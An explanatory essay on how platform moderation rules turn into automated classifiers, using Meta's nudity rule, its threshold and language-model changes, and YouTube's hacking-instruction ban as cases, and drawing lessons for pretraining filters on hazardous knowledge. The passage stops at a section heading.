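# How content moderation rules became automated classifiers, and what that predicts for filters on hazardous knowledge

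## From a written rule to an automatic removal

Content moderation is the work of finding posts, images and videos that break an online platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Volunteers can do this for a small forum, but not for Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the output of the two services at hundreds of billions of items in a single quarter. Platforms of that size let software make many of the decisions.

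Some of this software only recognises copies. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) reports that Facebook automatically blocked about 1.2 million attempts to upload the attacker's video in the 24 hours after the Christchurch mosque attack of March 2019. New posts are harder to judge, because a platform has to turn a written rule into a program that classifies posts, and the rule in the program may differ from the written one. AI developers have recently begun doing the same to keep dangerous knowledge out of the text their models are trained on.

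### One post on its way to removal

A platform might have this rule: "Do not sell, trade or give away prescription drugs. Discussing medicines, including their cost and disposal, is allowed." A user writes: "Dad passed in March. Still have 14 of his oxycodone and the pharmacy won't take them. What do people do with these?" Oxycodone is an opioid painkiller that people also sell illegally. The rule permits the post because the user wants to dispose of the pills safely.

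The rule and its exceptions make up the *written policy*, which can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. Even the written policy can leave things out, because no drafter foresees every post. If the policy had not included the word "disposal", this post would have had a much weaker claim to the exception.

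Reviewers work from more detailed *reviewer guidelines*, which are internal instructions for applying the policy to an item. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) explains that hundreds or thousands of people have to reach the same verdict on the same post, so platforms write "black and white codes" and largely forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion. Suppose that dealers on the imaginary platform have learned to hint that they are selling ("14 left, what do people do with these lol"). The guideline writers respond by telling reviewers to treat a post as an offer if it names a controlled drug, gives a quantity in the author's possession and invites replies. This rule catches the dealers, but it also catches bereaved people asking about disposal, so it narrows the disposal exception without anyone having decided to do so.

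A reviewer now opens the post, follows the guideline and marks it as a violation. That verdict is a *label*, which a program can learn from. Meta's reviewers have tools for highlighting slurs and looking up definitions, and they can pass hard cases to specialists, according to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024). Labels still go wrong. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) notes that annotators disagree with one another, and that relabelling old examples after a change of guidelines is often impractical. If the platform corrects its drug guideline next year, the oxycodone post may well keep its old label.

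Engineers use many thousands of labels to train a *classifier*, a program that scores each item for how likely it is to break the rule. A conventional classifier learns to predict reviewers' decisions from whatever features of the posts go along with them, here the name of an opioid, a number and a question mark. It is never given the policy itself. Its decisions also depend partly on chance. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained classifiers for toxic language several times with different random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that fix a model's starting state. The models were about equally accurate on average, but for roughly 30% of the texts the classification could change with the seed. The models often disagreed even on texts where the human annotators had been unanimous.

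To act on a score, a platform needs a *threshold*, the score above which it removes an item or sends it for review. Meta (2022) describes two systems, one that predicts whether a post breaks a rule and another that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a person. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the software may delete a post at once when a violation is nearly certain, and that less certain cases go to reviewers. Suppose the imaginary platform deletes posts that score above 0.90. If the oxycodone post scores 0.93, the platform deletes it without anyone having read it. A reviewer would read the post if it scored 0.88, and would apply the same guideline.

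The next step is the *action*. Here the penalty stops being proportionate to the violation, because the score measures how likely a violation is, not how serious it is, so a dealer and a grieving son may get the same penalty.

The last step is the *appeal*, in which the author of a removed post asks for a second review. Appeals restore some posts, but some authors never file one. Appeals also reveal almost no missed violations, because a dealer whose post stayed up has no reason to complain. And if the second reviewer uses the same guideline that led the first to a wrong decision, they will repeat the mistake.

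The right repair depends on which step failed. Meta rewrites the policy when the policy has a gap, updates its internal list and trains reviewers when a slur is missing from the list, and invests in better classifiers when its software cannot analyze image and text together. For the oxycodone post, a better classifier would do harm because it would reproduce the bad guideline more accurately.

### Counting the mistakes

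A *false positive* is a permitted item that the classifier flags, and a *false negative* is a forbidden item that it misses. Write TP for forbidden items correctly flagged, FP for false positives, FN for false negatives and TN for permitted items correctly left alone. Four measures then describe the classifier and the material it works on:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that break the rule.
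- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of permitted items that it flags.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / all items, the share of all items that break the rule.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse, but a classifier can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. If 1% of 1,000,000 posts break the rule, a classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags 9,000 of the 10,000 forbidden posts and 19,800 of the 990,000 permitted ones. Only 9,000 of its 28,800 flags are correct, so its precision is about 31%. If every flagged post is removed, more than two-thirds of the removals are mistakes.

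Nothing is wrong with the classifier as such. Permitted posts outnumber forbidden ones by 99 to 1, and a small share of a very large group is still a large number. The general formula, with b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, is

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

With r and f unchanged, a base rate of 10% gives a precision of 83%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Prevalence is the report's counterpart to the base rate, and at that level about 3 in 100 of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

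Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show this. Google warns in its guide for machine-learning developers that where 1% of items are positive, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The classifier in the example is 97.9% accurate, which is lower than the score for flagging nothing.

For the same reason, a precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the sample broke the rules. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and found that 2.7% broke the rules. Google's Gemini 3.5 model, given the platform's policy, had a precision of 0.55 on these posts. Its precision was 0.88 on a second set of posts that Bluesky had already labelled, 84% of which were violations. Their figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 15 of the 973 harmless posts in the random sample and about 110 of the 163 in the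 second set. Its precision was higher on the second set, despite the much higher error rate on harmless posts, because only 16% of the posts in that set were harmless.

Companies can also choose which figure to publish. Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on its two main services in a quarter. It also reports an enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook, so about nine in every hundred removals were mistakes. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of all content and the second is based only on removals. In the worked example, the platform could announce that it had wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of posts.

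Even the base rate depends on labels. Platforms estimate it from a labelled sample, so a change in labelling can change the estimate even when the content stays the same. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, and Meta attributed the rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold makes the classifier flag fewer posts, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. The first row below is the worked example. The other two use invented but plausible numbers to show what higher thresholds might do to the same million posts.

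| Threshold | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Violations missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 19,800 | 1,000 | 31% |
| Middle | 7,000 | 2,970 | 3,000 | 70% |
| High | 4,000 | 198 | 6,000 | 95% |

Raising the threshold from low to middle spares 16,830 permitted posts and lets through 2,000 more violations, or about eight posts spared for each extra miss. Raising it from middle to high spares another 2,772 posts and lets through another 3,000 violations, or less than one post spared for each extra miss. That second increase may be worth it for a rule against rude language, but probably not for a rule against threats of violence.

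Bluesky's own moderation system sat near the far end of this scale in the test by Majumdar and colleagues. Every post it flagged in the random sample was a violation, but it found only 12% of the violations. The sample held only about 27 violations, so the 12% figure is based on roughly three posts and could easily be off by a factor of two.

Meta moved in the same direction in 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. It then raised thresholds, switched off some of the more error-prone systems and added layers of review. By the end of March 2025, mistakes in the United States had halved. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to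 reduce mistakes and partly to more people sharing such content. The drop in mistakes seems worth that increase, but Meta had also stopped searching proactively for milder violations, and the figures do not separate the effect of the thresholds from that of the other changes.

A higher threshold helps only with low-confidence mistakes. The oxycodone post scored 0.93 because it fits the pattern that reviewers had learned to reject. An error in the guidelines or the labels can lead the classifier to make mistakes with very high confidence.

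### Three ways to automate a rule

The oldest method is a word list, or *blocklist*. If an item contains a listed word, the platform removes the item or checks it further. Lists take few resources to run, and anyone who has the list can see exactly what it will flag. But a list that includes "oxycodone" flags posts by pharmacists and reporters as well as dealers, and misses dealers who spell it with a zero. Gorwa and colleagues add that users work out what is on a list and change their wording to avoid it.

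A trained classifier can recognise phrasings that nobody listed and take some account of the surrounding words, but it needs many labelled examples. When the policy changes, someone has to produce new labels and retrain the model.

The newest method is to give a language model both the policy and the post and ask whether the post violates the policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that content violates a given policy, with a threshold chosen to meet a precision or recall target, so the arithmetic above still applies. Changing the rule now means editing the policy text, but the wording has become the weak point. Palla and colleagues found that rephrasing or reformatting a policy could change the verdicts even when its meaning stayed the same.

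Platforms combine the three. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced a gradual move towards more advanced AI systems and assured users that only the enforcement of its Community Standards would change, not the standards themselves. For people who post, however, changing how the standards are enforced largely amounts to changing the standards.

### Drift and proxies

*Drift* occurs when the enforced rule differs from the written one. It can exist from the start, as with the oxycodone post, which the policy allowed but the guidelines did not. It can also arise later, for instance when a platform amends its policy but keeps using a classifier trained on the old labels. Unlike a one-off error, drift follows a pattern, so someone who studied enough removals could write down the rule actually being enforced.

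Much drift comes from using a *proxy*, an easily detected feature such as a word or a topic, in place of what the policy forbids. For example, naming an opioid, giving a number and asking a question can together be a proxy for offering drugs. Proxies are unavoidable, and they work as long as the feature and the offence nearly always occur together. They fail on people who have an innocent reason to show the feature, often a recognisable group such as patients with chronic pain.

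Such a failure can be almost invisible in the overall figures. Suppose that 1,000 of the 990,000 permitted posts in the worked example come from a forum for pain patients, and that the classifier wrongly flags 600 of them, making the forum nearly unusable. If engineers corrected all 600 errors, the platform's false-positive rate would only fall from 2.00% to 1.94%.

### Filters for hazardous knowledge

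A language model first learns from a *pretraining corpus*, a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. A *hazardous-knowledge filter* removes text judged dangerous from that corpus, such as instructions that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so that the model does not learn it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that this protection lasts because a later user cannot reactivate a capability the model never acquired. It also concedes that research has not settled how to identify reliably, at scale, what to remove. Like content moderators, the builders of these filters start with a written rule and need to apply it to hundreds of millions of items. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document for harmfulness and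 removed those above a threshold. They had no labelled examples to start from, and they tried a list of names, trained classifiers, and a language model given the written rule. The research group EleutherAI, in *Deep Ignorance*, used a blocklist of about 6,000 terms followed by a classifier. It is easy to rely on proxies in this work because dangerous and useful biology share a vocabulary, as *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) stresses. A filter that has in effect learned to detect virology will also remove vaccine research, and a researcher whose paper is wrongly removed gets no notice and cannot appeal. The same mistake could affect several developers, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names shared filters as a common interest of all developers.

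## Meta's nudity rule and the breast cancer photographs

In 2008 Facebook's moderators mostly took down whatever made them feel bad. Dave Willner, who later co-wrote *CoPE*, joined a small moderation team there in November 2009 and found about one page of written guidance. It was a list of things to delete, including Hitler and naked people, with no reasons given.

A few colleagues in one office can manage with a page like that because they can discuss unusual cases. According to *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (Bickert, 2018), Facebook had more than 7,500 reviewers and worked in over 40 languages by April 2018. Bickert, who ran the company's content policy, called its rules "extremely prescriptive" and said they were meant to make reviewers' decisions as objective as possible. Facebook also audited its reviewers' accuracy every week, which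 only works if each post has one right answer.

Legal theorists would call this a move from standards to rules. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, and a limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule. Police officers may disagree about what is too fast, but they will read the same number off the radar gun. The drawback is that a careful driver doing 70 on an empty road breaks the rule, while a reckless one doing 60 in fog does not. Most of Facebook's Community Standards are rules in this sense.

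Until 2018, outsiders knew the reviewer guidelines only from leaks, including a large one to the Guardian in 2017. The leaked documents combined decision trees and rules of thumb with many examples of posts to remove. According to CJR's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018), they allowed a threat of violence against women or children to stay up if it was not too specific. Specificity was a proxy for seriousness, because a reviewer can check whether a threat names a person or a place but not whether its author means it.

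When Facebook published its guidelines in April 2018, Bickert said the public standards now closely mirrored the internal ones, but the published version was less detailed than the leaked documents and left out their examples. Some finer instructions have since come out through the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The Board's *Educational posts about ovulation* (2023) describes one. The public rule banned "imagery of sexual activity" outside a medical or health context. Meta's allowance for such contexts also covers images of "by-products of sexual activity", which can include vaginal secretions. Few users would have guessed that a photograph of cervical mucus in a fertility lesson needs a medical exception to a rule about sex.

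### A ban on something visible

In 2020 the Community Standard on nudity gave two reasons for its ban: some people are sensitive to such images, and a ban helps to keep out pictures of children and of people who never agreed to their publication. Nobody can tell from a photograph whether its subject agreed to publication, so the standard forbade something that reviewers could see, "uncovered female nipples", with exceptions for health-related situations, including breast cancer awareness.

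A reviewer can apply the ban by looking for a nipple in the image, but to apply the exception, they have to infer whether the purpose is to raise awareness from the caption, the words printed on the picture or the account that posted it. If engineers train a classifier to find nudity and let it delete what it finds, they have automated the ban without the exception.

### Eight photographs for Pink October

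In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink image to Instagram for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. It had a title in Portuguese and eight photographs of symptoms with short descriptions such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples, and in the other three the nipple was out of shot or behind a hand. The user added no caption, so all the evidence for the exception was in the image. A classifier trained to identify nudity in photos removed the post, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA* of January 2021. Facebook's systems had failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" at the top left of the image.

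The user appealed. In 2018 Bickert had promised that a person would always review appeals against nudity removals, typically within 24 hours. By 2020 Facebook was warning that the pandemic had cut its review capacity and that some appeals would get no human review. The company learned of the mistake only when the Board selected the case, and it restored the post in early December, after the campaign had ended.

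Facebook then asked the Board to drop the case, since both sides now agreed that the post should stay up. It also argued that the Board should judge only the outcome, not whether software or a person had produced it. The Board rejected both arguments. It reasoned that when software alone removes posts, "the content policies are essentially embedded into code", so a review of the policy has to include the software.

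The Board found that the post fell "squarely" within the exception, and Facebook agreed. It also tested the removal against international human rights law, which requires restrictions on speech to be clear and proportionate. The Board found the rules unclear because Instagram had its own, shorter Community Guidelines, which allowed pictures of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but did not mention breast cancer awareness. The removal notice had cited only those guidelines. The Board found the removal disproportionate because Facebook had relied on software with little ability to understand context. And because the rule treats male and female nipples differently, its mistakes mainly affect women.

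The Board called automated detection essential and accepted that software may have to immediately delete child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent, because the harm is immediate and irreparable. But Facebook has separate rules against such images, without the exceptions it makes for consensual nudity, and the Board wanted it to enforce those rules directly instead of over-enforcing the nudity rule. That seems right to the extent that software can tell the categories apart, which a classifier that only detects nudity cannot do.

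The recommendations went well beyond the one post. The Board asked Facebook to:

- improve its detection of text printed on images, so that systems would stop wrongly flagging breast cancer posts;
- tell users which specific rule they had broken, and whether automation had been used against them;
- let users appeal automated nudity removals to a person;
- audit a representative sample of automated removals continuously, and reverse and learn from the mistakes;
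- publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the share that human reviewers later reversed.

It also asked that Instagram's guidelines be changed to mention breast cancer awareness, and that the Community Standards take precedence where the two conflict.

### The repair

Improved recognition of text on images went live on Instagram in July 2021. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* also describes a commitment to better computer-vision signals, more training data and manual review where the software was less confident. Between 25 February and 27 March 2023 the improvements helped send 2,500 more items to human reviewers that Meta would previously have removed, or about 80 a day. Meta also added a classifier that recognises health content from the image itself. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) gives a total of 3,500 items over two 30-day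 periods. (The Board's ovulation decision had given the same total for a single period.)

The old system had evidently been making this mistake on a large scale, removing roughly 30,000 such items a year if the 2023 count was typical. It is harder to tell how well the new system works, because the figures include items that reviewers may then have removed and leave out any awareness posts that the software still deleted by itself.

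The design is still sensible, because a fairly crude detector can be good enough to decide whether a person looks at a post. The words "breast cancer" on a picture are only a proxy for an educational purpose, and a pornographer could print them too. But if the software wrongly detects a health context, a reviewer loses a little time, whereas wrongly detecting nudity used to get the user's post removed.

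### What the repair left undone

Meta had designed its fix for one disease, breast cancer. On 7 March 2023, during the period covered by its count of 2,500 items, an Instagram user posted a video under a Spanish headline that translates as "Ovulation - How to Recognize It?" The video showed vaginal discharge on someone's fingers, and the caption explained how cervical mucus changes over the menstrual cycle. Eight days later, in a Facebook group for women in Pakistan with reproductive health conditions, a user answered a question about fertility with a photo of four types of cervical mucus, with an explanation printed over each. Meta's automated systems reported both posts and Meta removed them, though both included text explaining their medical purpose. After the Board asked about the posts, Meta agreed that its health allowance covered both.

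Breast cancer posts also remained at risk. In April 2014 a Facebook user posted an animated video on how to check one's breasts for signs of cancer. It drew fewer than 500 views, and Meta deleted it nine years later. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* leaves open why this happened after so long. The rule covered "imagery of real nude adults", so it arguably did not apply to an animated breast, and it made a named exception for breast cancer awareness. In its own *Breast Self-Exam* (2023), Meta conceded the error but did not specify whether software or a person had made it. The case is therefore weak evidence about the classifier but better evidence about the reach of the repair. Meta had described the repair as an improvement to Instagram's techniques, and this video was on Facebook.

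The Board also checked whether Meta had followed its earlier recommendations. Meta had shown that it had improved text detection. It said it already did the recommended audit of automated removals, but published nothing to demonstrate this. After assessing feasibility, it had declined to guarantee that users could appeal automated nudity removals to a person. Meta (2023) reported that in late 2022 it had finished introducing notices worldwide that told users whether a person or an automated system had removed their post. According to the Oversight Board, Meta was still working out in the third quarter of 2023 how to measure the share of automated removals that people later reversed.

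That missing statistic matters because the Board hears very few cases. It received 398,597 appeals in 2023 and issued 53 decisions. Each decision can expose a mistake like the ovulation removals, but only regular figures for each rule would show how common such mistakes are.

### Higher thresholds

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a broader remedy. Automated filters would focus on illegal content and high-severity violations, and Meta would act on milder ones only after someone reported a post. Meta would also require much higher confidence before a filter removed anything. In remarks quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*, he called this a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

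After the initial halving of mistaken removals in the United States, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave worldwide precision as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. For the first half of 2026, Meta reported about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Errors are still numerous. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* gives Meta's counts of wrong removals for the third quarter of 2025 as more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day across the two.

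A company that removes half as much content at the same precision makes half as many mistakes, so fewer mistakes need not mean more accurate removals. Meta's estimate for December 2024, one or two mistakes in every ten removals, corresponds to a precision of 80 to 90%, and the worldwide figures for late 2025 are near the top of that range. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, while action against bullying fell from 7.9 million items to 5.1 million. Some of the drop in hateful conduct removals may come from the written policy, which Meta changed in January 2025. Fewer removals probably explain much of the drop in mistakes, but the data can't confirm this because the figures for mistakes cover the United States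 and those for precision cover the world.

Wrong removals can also go unnoticed in the precision figure. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people estimate it by labelling a sample of removed items under the company's policies, sometimes with a second labeller and a third to break ties. If the guidelines misstate the policy, the labellers will tend to count a wrong removal as correct. Harm to a small group also barely changes an overall figure, as with the pain patients' forum. At the removal volumes of late 2025, another 7,500 wrongly deleted breast cancer posts in a quarter would lower Instagram's precision by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

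### The harm that gets through

The costs of removing less should show up in prevalence, which is based on how often people view content that breaks the rules. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, Meta has published these figures:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
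| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affect labels |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured prevalence of violent content roughly tripled in eighteen months. Meta attributes only part of the increase to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and a change in labelling makes the 2024 and 2026 figures hard to compare. Still, the drop at the end of 2025 suggests that automated detection does affect how much violence people see. Accepting more violent content in exchange for fewer mistakes looks less favourable than it did after one quarter.

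For other rules, prevalence may understate the change. The digital rights group SMEX (2025) objected that Meta had changed how it assessed violations such as hate speech, so stable figures probably did not reflect what was happening on its platforms. If a company narrows a rule, posts that used to break it are no longer counted, even though people still see them.

Critics of the new approach worried most about the violations that Meta would no longer look for. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including bullying and incitement to violence. Meta's later figures do not support this worst case, since it still acted on 5.1 million items of bullying in the first quarter. But the underlying concern is sound, because when a platform waits for reports, somebody has to see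 the post first, and that person may be its target. If all the members of a closed group approve of a post, perhaps nobody will report it.

By contrast, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes. EFF (2025) pointed to reports that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content, and hoped that Meta would extend its lighter moderation beyond prominent political topics in the United States. Wrong removals can also do harm that an appeal can't undo, as happened to the Brazilian user whose awareness post was not restored until December.

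Both sides have a point, and the right threshold depends on the rule. A low threshold makes sense for child abuse images, where a single missed picture does grave harm, but makes little sense for adult nudity, where a miss only means that someone sees a naked body. Even a high threshold would probably not have saved the Brazilian post, because it showed five uncovered nipples, which a nudity classifier detects with high confidence. The classifier was right about the nudity but had no way to take the exception into account.

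### From reviewers to language models

In March 2026, Meta announced a move to more advanced AI systems, which it expected to reduce its reliance on outside vendors over the next few years (Meta, 2026). In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught twice as much violating content as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta promised to compare the models with its most experienced reviewers, and to switch to AI-first enforcement only once the models had consistently outperformed its existing systems in all tests.

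By June Meta had shifted roughly half of its review requests from people to large language models, and it aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Meta told the newspaper that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. If reviewers got 100 cases in 1,000 wrong, the models would get about 87 wrong. This gain is far smaller than the one in the solicitation test, so the benefit probably varies a good deal from rule to rule.

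Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). These decisions are attractive as labels because someone has checked the post a second time. But they cover only removals that users contested, and a model trained on them can also learn the reviewers' habitual mistakes. Some employees complained that Meta was moving too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that the company had too few measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

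The nudity rule provides some of the best evidence for the change. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models. Overall precision on Facebook held at about 91%, so the extra enforcement did not visibly increase the share of mistakes. A model that can read Portuguese and has been given the exception should also handle the Brazilian post better than the 2020 classifier did. But Meta's announcements give no error rate for health-related nudity. The Oversight Board's co-chairs called the plans promising and urged Meta to publish its test results (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

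Appeals have become contentious again. In March, Meta announced that humans would continue to make the final decision when users appealed the loss of an account. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that AI moderation was deleting accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to AI.

In October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. It first blamed unusually high rates of activity, then gave a different explanation the next day. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign took Meta to the electoral court over restrictions on the campaign's reach, which Meta attributed to technical errors. Wallace does not trace either failure to the new language models. The measures Meta listed for the court included human review, within two hours,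 of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. In 2021 the Board had asked for human review of appeals against automated nudity removals, with no deadline, and Meta had refused.

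## YouTube's ban on hacking instructions and the security teachers it caught

Of the well-documented moderation rules, YouTube's ban on hacking instructions is the closest in subject to a filter on hazardous knowledge. It forbids a kind of teaching, and the harm depends on what a viewer later does with the lesson. Meta's classifier, by contrast, could detect the nudity its rule forbade, even though it missed the exception.

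In 2019 YouTube's policy on "harmful or dangerous content" listed examples such as instructions for killing people or making hard drugs. Another example was "instructional hacking and phishing" (phishing is tricking people into handing over information such as passwords), which meant "showing users how to bypass secure computer systems" or how to "steal user credentials and personal data". The technology news site The Register found this wording in an archived copy of the page from 5 April 2019, according to Slashdot's *YouTube Bans Content 'Showing Users How To Bypass Secure Computer Systems'*. 9to5Google's *YouTube no longer allows ‘instructional hacking and phishing’ videos* (2019) dates the addition to 2 July, almost three months later.

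YouTube insisted that its policy had not changed. According to The Register, quoted in Packt Hub's *YouTube's ban on instructional hacking and phishing videos receives backlash*, it had removed some hacking videos before, either because enough viewers complained or because moderators found they broke another rule. Still, a reviewer deciding quickly probably gives more weight to a concrete example than to a general ban on encouraging illegal activity.

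### The Null Byte strike

Kody Kinzie ran Null Byte, a YouTube channel for aspiring ethical hackers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. One of its videos covered Pixie Dust, a weakness in WPS, a feature for connecting devices to a Wi-Fi network. YouTube took the video down and gave the channel a strike, a penalty that blocked new uploads for a week. On 2 July Kinzie complained on Twitter that Null Byte could not post its Independence Day video about launching fireworks over Wi-Fi.

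Some outlets, including Slashdot and ITPro (*White hat gets firework hack restored on YouTube*), reported that YouTube had blocked the fireworks video. Kinzie corrected this in a tweet, reproduced in *YouTube Hacking Video Ban* (2019), saying that the channel had never uploaded that video and that the strike was for the one on Pixie Dust. The Pixie Dust video dealt with an attack on Wi-Fi security and fitted the wording of the rule fairly well, so the strike was not the crude confusion of topics that removing a video about fireworks would have been.

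Within days YouTube restored the video, along with others from the channel, and lifted the strike. It told Kinzie that its policy team had reviewed the video and found that the removal was a mistake, and that the timing of the new examples on its help page was a coincidence. The security company Acunetix reported that many in the field credited the quick reversal to public anger, which a less popular channel might not have provoked.

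It is not known whether a person or a machine made the first decision. Kate O'Flaherty, in an article carried by MacSurfer, wrote that it was unclear how YouTube was flagging such videos. The company told her only that with so many videos "sometimes we make the wrong call". According to YouTube's current description of the process, software acts alone when it is highly confident and otherwise sends the video to a reviewer. If a person misjudged the Pixie Dust video, that decision may have become a training label, and YouTube has not explained whether a successful appeal also corrects the training data.

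### The same lesson for attackers and defenders

Two videos could use the same screen recording of someone breaking into a Wi-Fi router. One narrator is testing their own router and ends by showing how to fix it, while the other explains how to use a neighbour's connection without paying. A reviewer who listens to the narration can tell the videos apart, but a thief can learn the attack equally well from either.

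A moderator therefore has to consider both why the teacher made the video and what viewers might do with it, and the answers can conflict. The 2019 example described only what happens on screen, as a proxy for harm to computer owners. Read literally, it covered most lessons in ethical hacking, because ethical hackers bypass secure systems.

*YouTube's Policy on Hacking Tutorials is Problematic*, a post published at the time on the security blog MalwareTech, pairs criminal uses of several skills with lawful ones. For example, someone who can write malware can use it to infect strangers' computers or to simulate an outbreak and test how well a company responds. The post says ordinary moderators probably couldn't tell a good hacking video from a bad one, and concludes that what matters is how a skill is taught and by whom.

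The security researcher John Opdenakker went further and told O'Flaherty that even videos by criminal hackers help defenders. That is often true, but the same argument would justify publishing an attack that nobody yet knows how to stop. Another researcher, Chrissy Morgan, asked whether YouTube would object to coverage of weaknesses that were already public and patched. Her question suggests a more workable test, because a reviewer can look up whether a weakness is public and whether a fix exists. Neither the 2019 example nor YouTube's present rule distinguishes public, patched weaknesses from others.

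YouTube has since rewritten the ban to depend on purpose, in effect moving from a rule back towards a standard. The *Harmful or dangerous content policy* now bans demonstrations of computer use "with the intent to steal credentials, compromise personal data, or cause serious harm". This wording does not cover a lesson like Null Byte's if the teacher is honest. It matches what YouTube presumably wants to prevent more closely, but it is harder to apply, because intent is not visible in a video and a dishonest uploader can recite the same disclaimer as an honest one.

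Two other bans in YouTube's policy do not mention intent. The ban on phishing covers any instructions for deceiving people out of private information, and the other covers showing viewers how to get unauthorised access to paid software. A trainer who shows office workers how criminals put together a phishing email could still break the phishing ban, and would need an exception.

### What the exception asks of a teacher

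YouTube makes exceptions for videos with educational, documentary, scientific or artistic (EDSA) context. It says it first decides whether a video breaks a rule, and then whether the context excuses it. Uploaders can provide that context by giving basic facts about what the video shows, including criticism or opposing views, or discouraging viewers from copying a dangerous act. "Don't try this at home" may not be enough without an explanation of the possible harm. The context can go in the footage, narration, title or description, but may not count in comments, tags or the channel description. Even a well-prepared video isn't guaranteed an exception.

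These requirements suit footage of surgery or a dangerous stunt better than a hacking lesson. A security teacher wants students to copy the demonstration on their own equipment, so a warning against imitation would defeat the purpose. The teacher's reputation is little help either, because YouTube promises in *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* to enforce its policies consistently regardless of the speaker or their background. That rules out MalwareTech's test of who is teaching. YouTube has a decent reason for this, since judging people by reputation would favour established channels over new ones.

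The exception may not be available for hacking at all. YouTube lists material that may be banned whatever its context, and the list includes instructions for using computers to "compromise personal data or cause serious harm to others". This entry leaves out the word "intent". A teacher is therefore safest if the reviewer finds no violation, because a reviewer who finds one may never weigh the educational context. An earlier version of the page was stricter. Its wording was that such content "isn't allowed", which YouTube has since changed to "may not be allowed". In December 2025 the company extended its exceptions to public-interest material such as parliamentary proceedings and campaign speeches (Naidu, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*, 2025), but this change does not help someone teaching network security.

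### Spring 2020, with fewer reviewers

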